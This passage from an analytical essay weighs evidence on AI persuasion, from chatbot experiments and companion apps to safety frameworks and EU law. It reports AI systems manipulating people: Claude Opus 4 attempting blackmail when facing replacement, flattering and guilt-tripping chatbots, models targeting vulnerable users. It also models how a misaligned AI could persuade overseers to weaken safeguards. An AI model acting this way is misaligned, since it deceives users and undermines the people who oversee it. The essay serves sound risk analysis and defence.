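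Foreign propaganda provides stronger evidence. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. OpenAI can find such accounts from its own records whether or not anyone believes the posts, so it probably didn't catch only the failures. Access to a language model was evidently not enough to win an audience. But these operations date from 2024 or earlier, and they mostly broadcast to strangers.

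### How much the missing evidence proves

The harder the effects of AI persuasion are to see, the weaker their apparent absence is as evidence against it. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) notes that journalists and the public can object to a misleading political advertisement, but only the user sees a chatbot conversation.

Modest effects are also too small to detect in election results. If AI conversations reached 1% of voters and changed one in 25 of their votes, 0.04% of all votes would change, and the gap between two candidates would move by 0.08 percentage points. The polling error that Tadepalli cites was about 50 times as large. An effect this small would rarely decide an election, so the sceptics could accept that it exists. It would matter more in Ruth's case, because a bad savings decision costs her just as much whether or not it shows up in national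 statistics.

Another reply to the sceptics is that companies and campaigns have only just started to use these methods. Perplexity, an AI search company, began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft followed a few months later. OpenAI announced only on 16 January 2026 that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

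Political candidates are learning to influence the answers chatbots give voters. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports on CampSight, a tool that shows candidates how chatbots describe them. One candidate for a transit board in the Denver area found that chatbots didn't seem to have information about his race, so he set up profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website. The profiles helped voters, but a dishonest campaign could plant misleading material the same way. A voter who then asked a chatbot about the race would have no reason to suspect the campaign.

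The attention problem largely disappears in such cases because the user starts the conversation. A campaign has to persuade strangers to answer a text, while Ruth goes to her bank's assistant with a question. The sceptics are probably right about unsolicited messages, but their evidence has little bearing on assistants that people already consult. Linch weighs the weak real-world results more heavily than the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasiveness somewhere between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's. This single rating is hard to apply to Ruth because it averages over settings where AI has very different advantages.

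Better evidence would have to come from real use. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists monitoring real chat logs as one way to measure influence. Logs could show how often an assistant recommended the fixed account and how customers responded. To measure the assistant's influence, the company would also have to give some customers, chosen at random, a neutral assistant for comparison. Outsiders can't run that test without the company's help.

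### Ordinary advice and hidden leanings

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, tested advice from an AI that had no instructions to persuade anyone. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and a control group decided alone. The researchers told people truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a human. The final sample of 572 included the human advisers.

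| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 |
| Another participant | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The AI group gave £4.60 less than the control group, and the true difference plausibly lies between about £10 less and £1 more. It is therefore unlikely that talking to the AI raised donations much, but a substantial fall remains possible.

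People still rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advisers' (by 0.91 standard deviations). The AI wrote an average of 525 words, compared with 65 for the humans. Ratings like these are evidently a poor guide to whether an adviser changed what someone did.

These results don't contradict the expert study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. That AI was told to raise money, while Maier and colleagues' AI mostly accommodated what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. The stakes were low in both experiments. Linch objects that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, and Maier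 and colleagues' participants had only a chance of winning the £97.

An AI with a hidden leaning had far more influence in an experiment by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions"), a Ukrainian news article, describes how 50 professional analysts used the AI agent Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictitious farming cooperative. They made four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the AI would favour, and the researchers didn't tell the analysts. The AI had instructions to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to give way if the evidence favoured the other option.

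The analysts picked the AI's option 86% of the time. If the AI had had no influence, they would have agreed with it about half the time, because its side was chosen by coin toss. The 86% rate would result if 72% of choices followed the AI and half of the other 28% matched it by chance. Analysts who already held a view switched 60% of the time when the AI opposed it, compared with 6% when the AI agreed.

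Although 77% of the analysts used the AI's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, only 15% openly acknowledged borrowing them. About half (52%) considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, but the AI had influenced them about as much as everyone else. These figures don't measure how often analysts detected the AI's influence, because an analyst who doesn't acknowledge an argument may still know where it came from. They do suggest that expertise offers limited protection when a question has no clearly right answer.

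The AI had less influence on the analysts' decision about whether to expand the programme. When it recommended expansion, 54% of them supported expanding, compared with 36% when it advised against it. By then, they had calculated the programme's results and could compare them with a set threshold. This fits the earlier evidence that people judge advice better when they have something to check it against, although the AI's earlier advice may have affected the calculations. The researchers deliberately gave the AI strong leanings, so its influence may be weaker in everyday work.

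### Who noticed, and what they noticed

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Linch reports that the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. It ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing people's minds. In OpenAI's own test, in which contractors rated written arguments, the same model reached about the 78th percentile. The results might differ because the AI invented identities on Reddit, or because persuading the person who posted an opinion is different from impressing a paid rater.

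The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them, after it was over. The researchers reported that no user had suggested an AI wrote the comments. Some users may have suspected it without saying so, since the forum's rules discourage them from accusing each other of bad faith, and anyone with doubts could have just scrolled past. The people who posted had also asked to hear counterarguments, so the AI didn't have to compete for their attention.

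A documentary researcher did notice when an AI tool misrepresented her. In The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, she describes a website that offered to help people write to California's attorney general about Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. She typed a sentence thanking him for trying to block the merger. The website's draft described a period of hardship she had never mentioned and urged him to drop his opposition.

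She was well placed to catch this because her job involves verifying footage, she had helped write guidelines on the use of AI in documentaries, and she took a screenshot before the draft arrived. The tool had also reversed her opinion, which is about the easiest change to spot. Someone with no firm view might have sent the letter, and even a careful reader could miss a draft that exaggerated an opinion they already held. The founder of the company behind the tool calls the letters "AI-assisted", and senders can review them before they go out.

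Fraud experiments usually measure whether people comply, not whether they have doubts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people. Tailored emails written by AI got 54% of recipients to click a link, as did those written by human experts, while generic emails got 12%. Some of those who clicked may have been suspicious but curious.

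Romance fraud takes longer because the fraudster has to build trust first. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gilad Gressel and colleagues, compared AI and human operators in a one-week trial. People trusted the AI more, and 46% complied with its request, compared with 18% for the human operators. The trial was too small to estimate the gap reliably, but it suggests that AI's advantage isn't limited to short debates about policy.

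During tests in Britain in July 2026, an open-source maintainer, someone who decides which changes go into a freely shared program, resisted pressure from an AI agent. One case can't show how often other people would give in. It is also evidence of resistance rather than detection, because a maintainer can reject a bad request without working out who made it or why.

Suspicion can also be misplaced. Schneier on Security mentions widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that the chatbot's answers contained paid placements. At the time, OpenAI had announced only that it would soon begin testing advertisements. Assuming it had no undisclosed placements, these users were wrong. An honest product recommendation can look exactly like a paid one, and users have no way to check.

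### Months with the same system

Few experiments follow people for long enough to show how manipulation builds up. In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tried to study longer exchanges by having language models play the users. These simulated users accepted a malicious assistant's recommendation in 15% of cases when there was no further exchange, and in 36% when there was one more turn and the assistant had a chance to plan.

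The assistants typically began by agreeing with the user's goal, then stressed its risks and gradually introduced an alternative. This is a plausible way to manipulate a person, but the percentages apply only to the models, which may be more compliant than people. One extra turn is also very different from months of daily use.

Companies that make companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, have an obvious reason to keep users talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how popular apps respond when users say goodbye. Roughly four in ten responses used a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such responses increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

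People seemed to stay out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some kept writing in order to object. The tactics also made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to want to stop using it. A user can therefore notice the manipulation and still be influenced by it, at least for a few more messages. A company that measures success by the length of each conversation might keep using these tactics even if they eventually drive users away.

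Flattery is harder to notice because it is pleasant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), a paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and colleagues, found that language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. After discussing a personal conflict with a flattering AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. The word "dependence" in the title is based on that willingness, which suggests how a habit could start but doesn't measure the effects on people who have relied on a chatbot for months.

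Maier and colleagues criticise that comparison because its human data came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. In their own experiment, human advisers had almost the same instructions as the AI, but the difference remained. The AI endorsed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, and the human advisers did so in 47%. The more an adviser agreed with people, the less manipulative they thought the adviser was (a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers). A manipulator could exploit this by agreeing with someone for weeks before steering them on an important decision.

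Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, expects people to trust models less if they start to spread lies. That would limit long-term manipulation, but only where people discover the lies. In the conspiracy experiments, trust didn't fall after the AI misled people, because they didn't yet know they had been misled. Ruth will learn about the £180 charge if she ever withdraws her money early. If the same assistant tells her that she was right in a quarrel with her sister, she may never learn otherwise, especially if the sisters stop speaking.

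## Judging the role of persuasion in catastrophic scenarios

Some researchers worry that persuasive AI could contribute to catastrophes, such as an AI that nobody can control or a government that nobody can remove. Persuasion can't cause either on its own. *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* describes it as a weak link in chains of events such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or the loss of human control.

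There are three main scenarios, and each needs something different from persuasion.

| Scenario | What persuasion has to achieve | What else has to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned AI wins over its overseers | One or a few people with the right access act on the AI's behalf | The AI has a harmful goal, nobody stops it in time, and it can do great damage once free |
| A small group uses AI to gain or keep power | Enough people vote for the group, obey it or stay silent | The group gets people's attention, and rivals, courts and the press fail to stop it |
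| Many AI systems weaken a society's judgement | Large numbers of people form worse beliefs, though nobody planned it | Other ways of correcting mistakes fail, and a serious danger arrives in the meantime |

A catastrophic scenario can be unlikely even if persuasion is easy, because every other step also has to happen. If persuasion were certain to work but each of three other steps had a 20% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the scenario would have a 0.8% chance of happening.

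### An AI that wins over its overseers

A misaligned AI pursues a goal that its developers or users don't want. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers such an AI helping staff with research at the company that built it. The paper uses an argument associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that AIs with very different goals have similar intermediate aims, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody can restrict you or switch you off. Employees can lift restrictions, so a misaligned AI would have a reason to influence them.

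For this to end in catastrophe:

1. The AI must acquire a harmful goal and keep it throughout training.
2. It must try to influence employees.
3. Someone with enough authority must give it access or weaken a safeguard.
4. Colleagues and monitoring software must fail to catch this in time.
5. The AI must be able to use its new freedom to cause enormous harm.

The evidence for the second step is mostly about models' propensity to manipulate. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The test shows that a model will sometimes attempt manipulation in a situation designed to elicit it, but not how often such situations arise at work or whether a real engineer would have given in.

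For the third step, Dassanayake and colleagues argue that attacks would probably succeed within a few years if companies had no specific defences. But in July 2025 they thought it unlikely that the systems of the time could carry out advanced attacks. The expert study has since shown AI out-persuading world-champion debaters, which makes their forecast more plausible. Still, changing a stranger's view of a policy is very different from getting an engineer to break a rule she is paid to uphold. A software maintainer who faced pressure from an AI agent in July 2026 refused.

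Their definition of manipulation is wider than the one used here, because it includes bribes, threats and arguments that appeal to apparently valid reasons. That makes sense for a security team, which loses a safeguard even if the employee who removed it was persuaded by a very good argument. Teaching staff to spot manipulative tactics would therefore not be enough, because some employees might act in good faith on reasons they had thought about carefully.

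### The AI-box games

The best-known test of this scenario used a person in place of the AI. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it could communicate only by text. They couldn't imagine anything it might write that would make them release it. He offered to play the AI in a private chat with a "gatekeeper", who would get $10 from him for keeping him in. A second game, with a different gatekeeper, was for $20.

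He says he won both. He later played three more games for larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Nobody outside the games knows how he won, because his rules forbid both players to reveal anything but the result. He didn't want onlookers to read the transcript and decide that they would have held out.

Three wins in five games is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Others have since written about their own games. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one gatekeeper's account, and Tuxedage reports two wins and criticises the original rules in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. People who win are more likely to write about the game, so such reports can't provide a success rate either.

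Some of the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after his first two games favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours, can't consult friends and alone decides whether to release the AI. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has offered, the AI's player decides the result. Other rules favour the gatekeeper, who can refuse for any reason or none, while the AI's player can't offer real money or win by a trick. A real AI might have months rather than hours, and its gatekeeper would have to consider real consequences.

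The games disprove the claim that someone who can't imagine being persuaded is safe. They are much weaker evidence about a company with several overseers who talk to each other. Yudkowsky suggested testing this with a committee of gatekeepers, or by letting a gatekeeper report private conversations to the others. These variants are closer to how a careful company would work, and the numbers below suggest that reporting could matter more than anyone's willpower.

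### Why average shifts say little about overseers

An AI's average effect on people can be a poor measure of danger when it needs to persuade only one of them. Suppose any one of 100 employees could give an AI a dangerous permission, and researchers measure their willingness on a scale from 0 to 100. Everyone starts at 5. One AI raises everyone to 15, a shift of 10 points, which is about what a conversation achieved in the levers study, but nobody is close to agreeing. A second AI moves one employee from 5 to 95 and has no effect on the other 99. It gets the permission, even though its average shift is 0.9 points, which is smaller than the margin of error in the expert study.

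The figure that matters here is the chance that at least one person gives in. If each of 100 people independently has a 1% chance of being persuaded, the chance that they all hold out is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one gives in is about 63%.

But people can also notice an attempt and report it. Suppose each approach succeeds 1% of the time, leads to a report 20% of the time and otherwise comes to nothing, and that the first report ends the campaign. For every success there are 20 reports, so the first decisive event is a success in only one case out of 21. The general formula, for a campaign that continues until something happens, is:

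chance of success before any report = success rate ÷ (success rate + report rate)

This gives 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The table shows the chance at other reporting rates, assuming up to 100 approaches and the same 1% success rate.

| Approaches that lead to a report | Chance of a success before any report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 2% | 32% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 40% | 2% |

These numbers are all assumptions, but they show how valuable even poor detection could be. A 20% reporting rate is close to the 22.3% of shoppers who reported bias in the persuasion group of the sponsored-book experiments. That rate seems poor for shoppers, who each benefit only from what they notice themselves. In a company that takes every report seriously, the same rate would cut the danger from 63% to 5%, because each employee's report protects the others.

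In one respect, the comparison makes employees seem more likely to report bias than they would be. A survey asked the shoppers about bias, but an employee would have to raise it unprompted, perhaps about a tool her team depends on.

False alarms are also a problem. If staff have 10,000 honest conversations with the AI each week and report 1% of them, investigators get 100 false reports. If that workload leads them to dismiss nine reports in ten, the useful reporting rate falls from 20% to 2%, and the chance of a success rises to 32%. d′ therefore matters here as well, because a warning that makes employees report everything could leave the company no safer.

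### When people are not independent

Both calculations assume that each person responds independently, but employees have similar training, hear the same arguments and influence each other. They may also all be talking to copies of the same AI.

Shared weaknesses can make the first calculation too pessimistic. The 1% might reflect uncertainty about the AI rather than differences between people, with a 1% chance that it could persuade everyone and a 99% chance that it could persuade no one. In that case, the chance that at least one of the 100 people gives in is 1%, not 63%.

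A shared weakness makes a committee easier to persuade. If three people must all approve a request and each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that all three do is one in a million. If they share a weakness, so that either all of them give in or none do, the chance is 1%, or 10,000 times higher. Adding approvers therefore helps much less if they all get their information from the AI seeking approval. An opposing adviser, as in the debate experiments, would help more.

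Colleagues also influence each other's reactions. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter until they had given what they believed were the strongest electric shocks. When two apparent fellow participants refused to go on, only 10% went that far. An employee who objects openly might therefore improve security by more than her own vote does. By the same logic, an enthusiastic convert could win over others.

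Susceptibility and reporting may also be linked. For example, 80 of the 100 employees might never give in and report a quarter of the approaches made to them, while the other 20 give in 5% of the time and never report anything. Across all 100, the average rates are still 1% for giving in and 20% for reporting. But if only those 20 people work with the AI, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 64%, with no reports. A company that surveyed its whole staff would miss this risk because it would see only the averages.

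A model could also behave differently with different people. Dassanayake and colleagues cite research by Williams and colleagues (2025) in which language models trained to earn good ratings from users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving appropriately with others. Such a model could look harmless when tested on a typical sample of people.

Even an honest test on the right people would have to be very large. If researchers try an AI on 300 people and nobody gives in, they can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. But at a rate just under 1%, the AI could still have a 63% chance of persuading at least one of 100 employees. To keep that chance below 1%, the rate for each person must be below about 0.01%, and showing this would take a test on about 30,000 people, none of whom give in. No company has that many security staff available to test, so ruling out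 this scenario also requires evidence about the company's other safeguards.

### A small group that wants power

In the second scenario, a group uses the AI deliberately. The group needs a persuasive model with no effective safeguards, a way to make people listen, and a large enough effect on what those people do. It then has to use that effect to gain office or obedience before its opponents respond, and prevent anyone from reversing those gains later.

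The first step, getting a persuasive model, looks easy, since Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely available model as persuasive as GPT-4o. Some leading companies' models may also help. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from FAR.AI, tests whether models will try to persuade people towards harmful ends such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had improved and almost never complied on extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, even when nothing was done to bypass its safeguards. The paper tests only whether models will try, so it can't show whether their attempts would radicalise anyone.

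Getting people's attention is harder, as the American midterm campaigns found when their texts went unanswered, but it is much less of an obstacle for a group that already holds power. A government that controls the news, the schools and the AI assistants people use every day doesn't need strangers to reply to a message. It could also use AI to read everything its citizens write, so a few officials could do censorship that once took thousands. Persuasive AI may therefore be more dangerous as a way to keep power than as a way to win it.

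Average shifts are more informative here than in the overseer scenario, because elections and protests depend on large numbers of people. But small effects can build up when people recruit each other. Suppose each supporter of a movement recruits an average of 0.95 new supporters before losing interest. The movement shrinks, and the 20th round of recruits is about a third the size of the original group. If AI makes recruitment 10% more effective, each supporter recruits an average of 1.045 people and the movement grows instead, with the 20th round 2.4 times the size of the original group.

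The same calculation applies to the group's rivals if they have the same tools. The voter experiments measured what happens when a person hears from one side's chatbot. If both sides have chatbots, much of the effect might cancel out. The side telling the truth would not reliably have an advantage, since Costello and colleagues found that arguments for and against conspiracy theories moved beliefs about equally. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether both sides have equal access to the tools, and an established government is well placed to make access unequal.

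Some seizures of power need only a few people, such as the officers who command a capital's troops. The calculations for overseers also apply to these cases, including the value of someone who reports an attempt to persuade them.

### A society that judges less well

In the third scenario, which requires no malicious actor, people come to rely on AI systems for news, advice and company, and many of those systems share a bias towards telling them what they like to hear. Friends, newspapers and experts correct fewer mistakes because they use the same systems. The society then mishandles a problem that demands good collective judgement, such as a pandemic, a threat of war or a decision about AI itself.

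There is a commercial reason to expect such a bias. Developers can easily find out whether users liked an answer, but checking whether it was correct may take an expert and a lot of time. Training on what users like tends to produce agreeable systems. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argues that AI may persuade people even when nobody designed it to, and predicts that ongoing relationships with humanlike systems will increase its influence. The flattering models that left people more convinced they were right in their quarrels are a small example of unintended persuasion.

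This is the hardest of the three scenarios to test, because experiments can randomly assign individual people to chatbots but not whole countries. If AI made everyone slightly worse at judging evidence, there would be no unaffected group for comparison, and people would continue to blame politicians, social media or each other for the decline.

History isn't much of a guide, either. Radio carried dictators' propaganda as well as accurate news, and historians can't rerun the twentieth century without it to measure its effect. People have often predicted that a new medium would ruin public judgement, and they have tended to be too confident, which is a reason to want stronger evidence for similar predictions about AI.

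AI could also improve a society's judgement. A good assistant could tell Ruth about a withdrawal charge that her sister had never heard of. Whether the overall effect is good probably depends on how often AI systems are right and whether they make the same mistakes. If five independent sources each have a 10% chance of making a particular mistake, the chance that all five make it is one in 100,000, but it rises to 10% if all five rely on one model with the same error rate.

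### The sceptical case

Decades of research on human persuasion give reasons to doubt that AI will ever talk most people into most things. Familiar sales techniques have modest effects. For example, getting someone to agree to a small request before making a larger one explains only 2% to 3% of the variation in whether they comply. Flattery is more reliable at getting people to like the flatterer than at getting the flatterer a reward. Researchers have looked for a class of brilliant, ruthless manipulators and have not found one, and the expert study found no such outlier either.

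If the limits on persuasion come from human minds rather than from the persuaders' skill, a much cleverer AI would face them too. Mercier's work also suggests this. On this view, companies should worry less about a single irresistible conversation and more about long-term dependence on AI companions, and put most of their security effort into other weaknesses.

The argument about human limits has some force, but "2% to 3% of the variation" makes the effects seem smaller than they are. In a group where half the people comply, an effect of that size is equivalent to raising compliance from 42% to 58%. A change that large in how likely staff are to break a security rule would matter to a company.

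Human persuaders also have limited time. A salesman can't spend months with each customer, while the partners and friends who influence us most can spend that long with us. AI systems could give that sort of attention to millions of people at once. We can learn little about such relationships from research on strangers making brief requests. The failure to find human super-persuaders also doesn't prove that there can't be artificial ones, because the AI in the expert study already beat the best human estimate by about four points.

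The better argument for doubting the importance of persuasion is that an AI may not need it. An AI capable of planning a takeover might find it easier to exploit faulty software than to win over a suspicious engineer. If so, a company could make its staff perfectly resistant to manipulation and still lose control of the AI. But this argument only shifts the danger to software, and an AI that fails to exploit the software might try to manipulate the staff next.

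Evidence that most people resist manipulation is of limited use in judging the overseer scenario. Evidence about whether overseers report manipulation attempts and whether they share the same weaknesses would be more useful. The sceptics have a stronger case about mass persuasion by strangers, because the small effects measured so far are relevant there. Neither side has much evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

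### Google DeepMind's threshold

Companies have to decide what to do with a model before researchers resolve any of this. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The current version (Google DeepMind, 2026) is dated 17 April 2026.

Google DeepMind's framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls this level exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

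An earlier "alert threshold" is meant to give Google DeepMind time to act before a model reaches the level. Before publicly releasing a model that had reached the level, the company would have to add safeguards and review a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

No Gemini model for which Google DeepMind has reported a result has triggered the manipulation alert. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found the model more manipulative than material made without AI, but not significantly more so than earlier models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. These tests build on experiments like those of Akbulut and colleagues, who compared a chatbot with information cards.

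An odds ratio of 3.6 can describe very different situations. If 35% of people change their minds after reading the cards, about 66% do after talking to the AI. If only 1% do after reading the cards, about 3.5% do after talking to the AI. The larger change could matter a great deal in an election, but the smaller one could matter more to a security team, because if 100 people each independently had a 3.5% chance of being persuaded, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was. The model card doesn't give the odds ratio that would trigger the alert, so outsiders can't tell how close Gemini came.

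The manipulation level covers misuse, or harm by people who use the model. A misaligned AI that influenced its own overseers would fall under a separate level, for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches that level when Google DeepMind can't rule out that, without further precautions, it would significantly undermine human control. The split is reasonable because the two dangers need different safeguards. But a model's ability to persuade staff could go untested if the manipulation team tests persuasion only on members of the public and the misalignment team tests only whether a model can evade monitoring software.

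The framework also measures a model's ability to manipulate, not its willingness. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the manipulation alert threshold, yet in FAR.AI's tests it complied with almost any request to persuade. A model this compliant may be safe enough today if its abilities are modest, but its developer would have to make it less willing to manipulate before those abilities grew.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on Google DeepMind's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The framework also lets the company consider similar models that are already public. If a rival has released an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That may be correct for each release, but if every company reasons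 this way, the least careful company sets the safety standard for all of them.

### OpenAI's decision and the safety-case alternative

OpenAI, by contrast, tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and the ability of models to act autonomously. It rated GPT-4o barely "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an essay on how companies present such tests, uses that assessment as its main case study.

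In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework. It planned to deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracked only risks that met several criteria, including that the harm would be severe and either sudden or irreversible. A gradual change in public opinion doesn't fit that description well.

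Google DeepMind makes a similar judgement about speed. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach the manipulation level, partly because it expects the harm to develop slowly and society to be able to defend itself. This reasoning applies to the third scenario and much of the second, but not to the first, in which one employee could do something irreversible in an afternoon.

Other developers also test for manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation, along with cybersecurity and weapons, among the model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

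Dassanayake and colleagues propose that companies address manipulation explicitly in the safety case for using a model internally. A company could argue that the model isn't capable of a successful attack, that the company's controls would stop one, or that the model would not attempt one. They think the first argument can work for current systems and the last is the hardest to support, because a model may behave well if it recognises that it is being tested.

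Controls would include monitoring conversations, limiting how information passes from the AI to employees, and preparing employees to resist persuasion. The expert study offers some support for limiting information, since short, slow messages removed the AI's lead over the coached debaters. However, a research assistant held to that pace would not be much use, so a company might apply the limits only to requests that affect security.

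### What European law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. In both cases, the system must materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For the ban on manipulative techniques to apply, the system must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

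These conditions resemble the questions that researchers test in experiments on manipulation. If a European bank's assistant hid a withdrawal charge, a court would need to know whether the customer would have decided differently with the full facts. A randomised comparison can estimate this for a group of customers. Even if the customer would have decided differently, a loss of £180 to one person is unlikely to count as significant harm.

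The ban is less useful against the catastrophic scenarios. The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before a system goes on the market, when a misaligned AI might first influence its developers. It also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, an exemption that a government trying to keep power would probably invoke. And the ban targets particular systems that cause identifiable harm, while the third scenario involves many systems that each contribute a little.

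Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for such models. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and gives particular weight to influence that people can't reasonably detect. OpenAI signed the code only months after it had stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework, so its commitments in Europe are broader than that framework was.

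| Rule | AI wins over its overseers | Small group seeks power | Society judges less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | No | Yes | Only if someone misuses a model |
| Google DeepMind's stealth level | Yes | No | No |
| Article 5 | Mostly not before release | Partly, with an exemption for national security | Only where a particular system causes significant harm |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, mainly as loss of control | Yes | Partly |

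The code requires companies to define the level of risk they consider unacceptable, but lets them choose how to measure it. A company could therefore comply by testing how much its AI changes people's beliefs on average, which would help it judge the risk to elections but would be much less useful for judging whether the AI could manipulate the company's own security staff.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on AI persuasion but sets no upper limit on it. It concluded that in experiments, AI-generated content could change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that people were already using AI to manipulate others, though not yet widely. The expert study, published four months later, went beyond the first finding but provided no evidence about the second.
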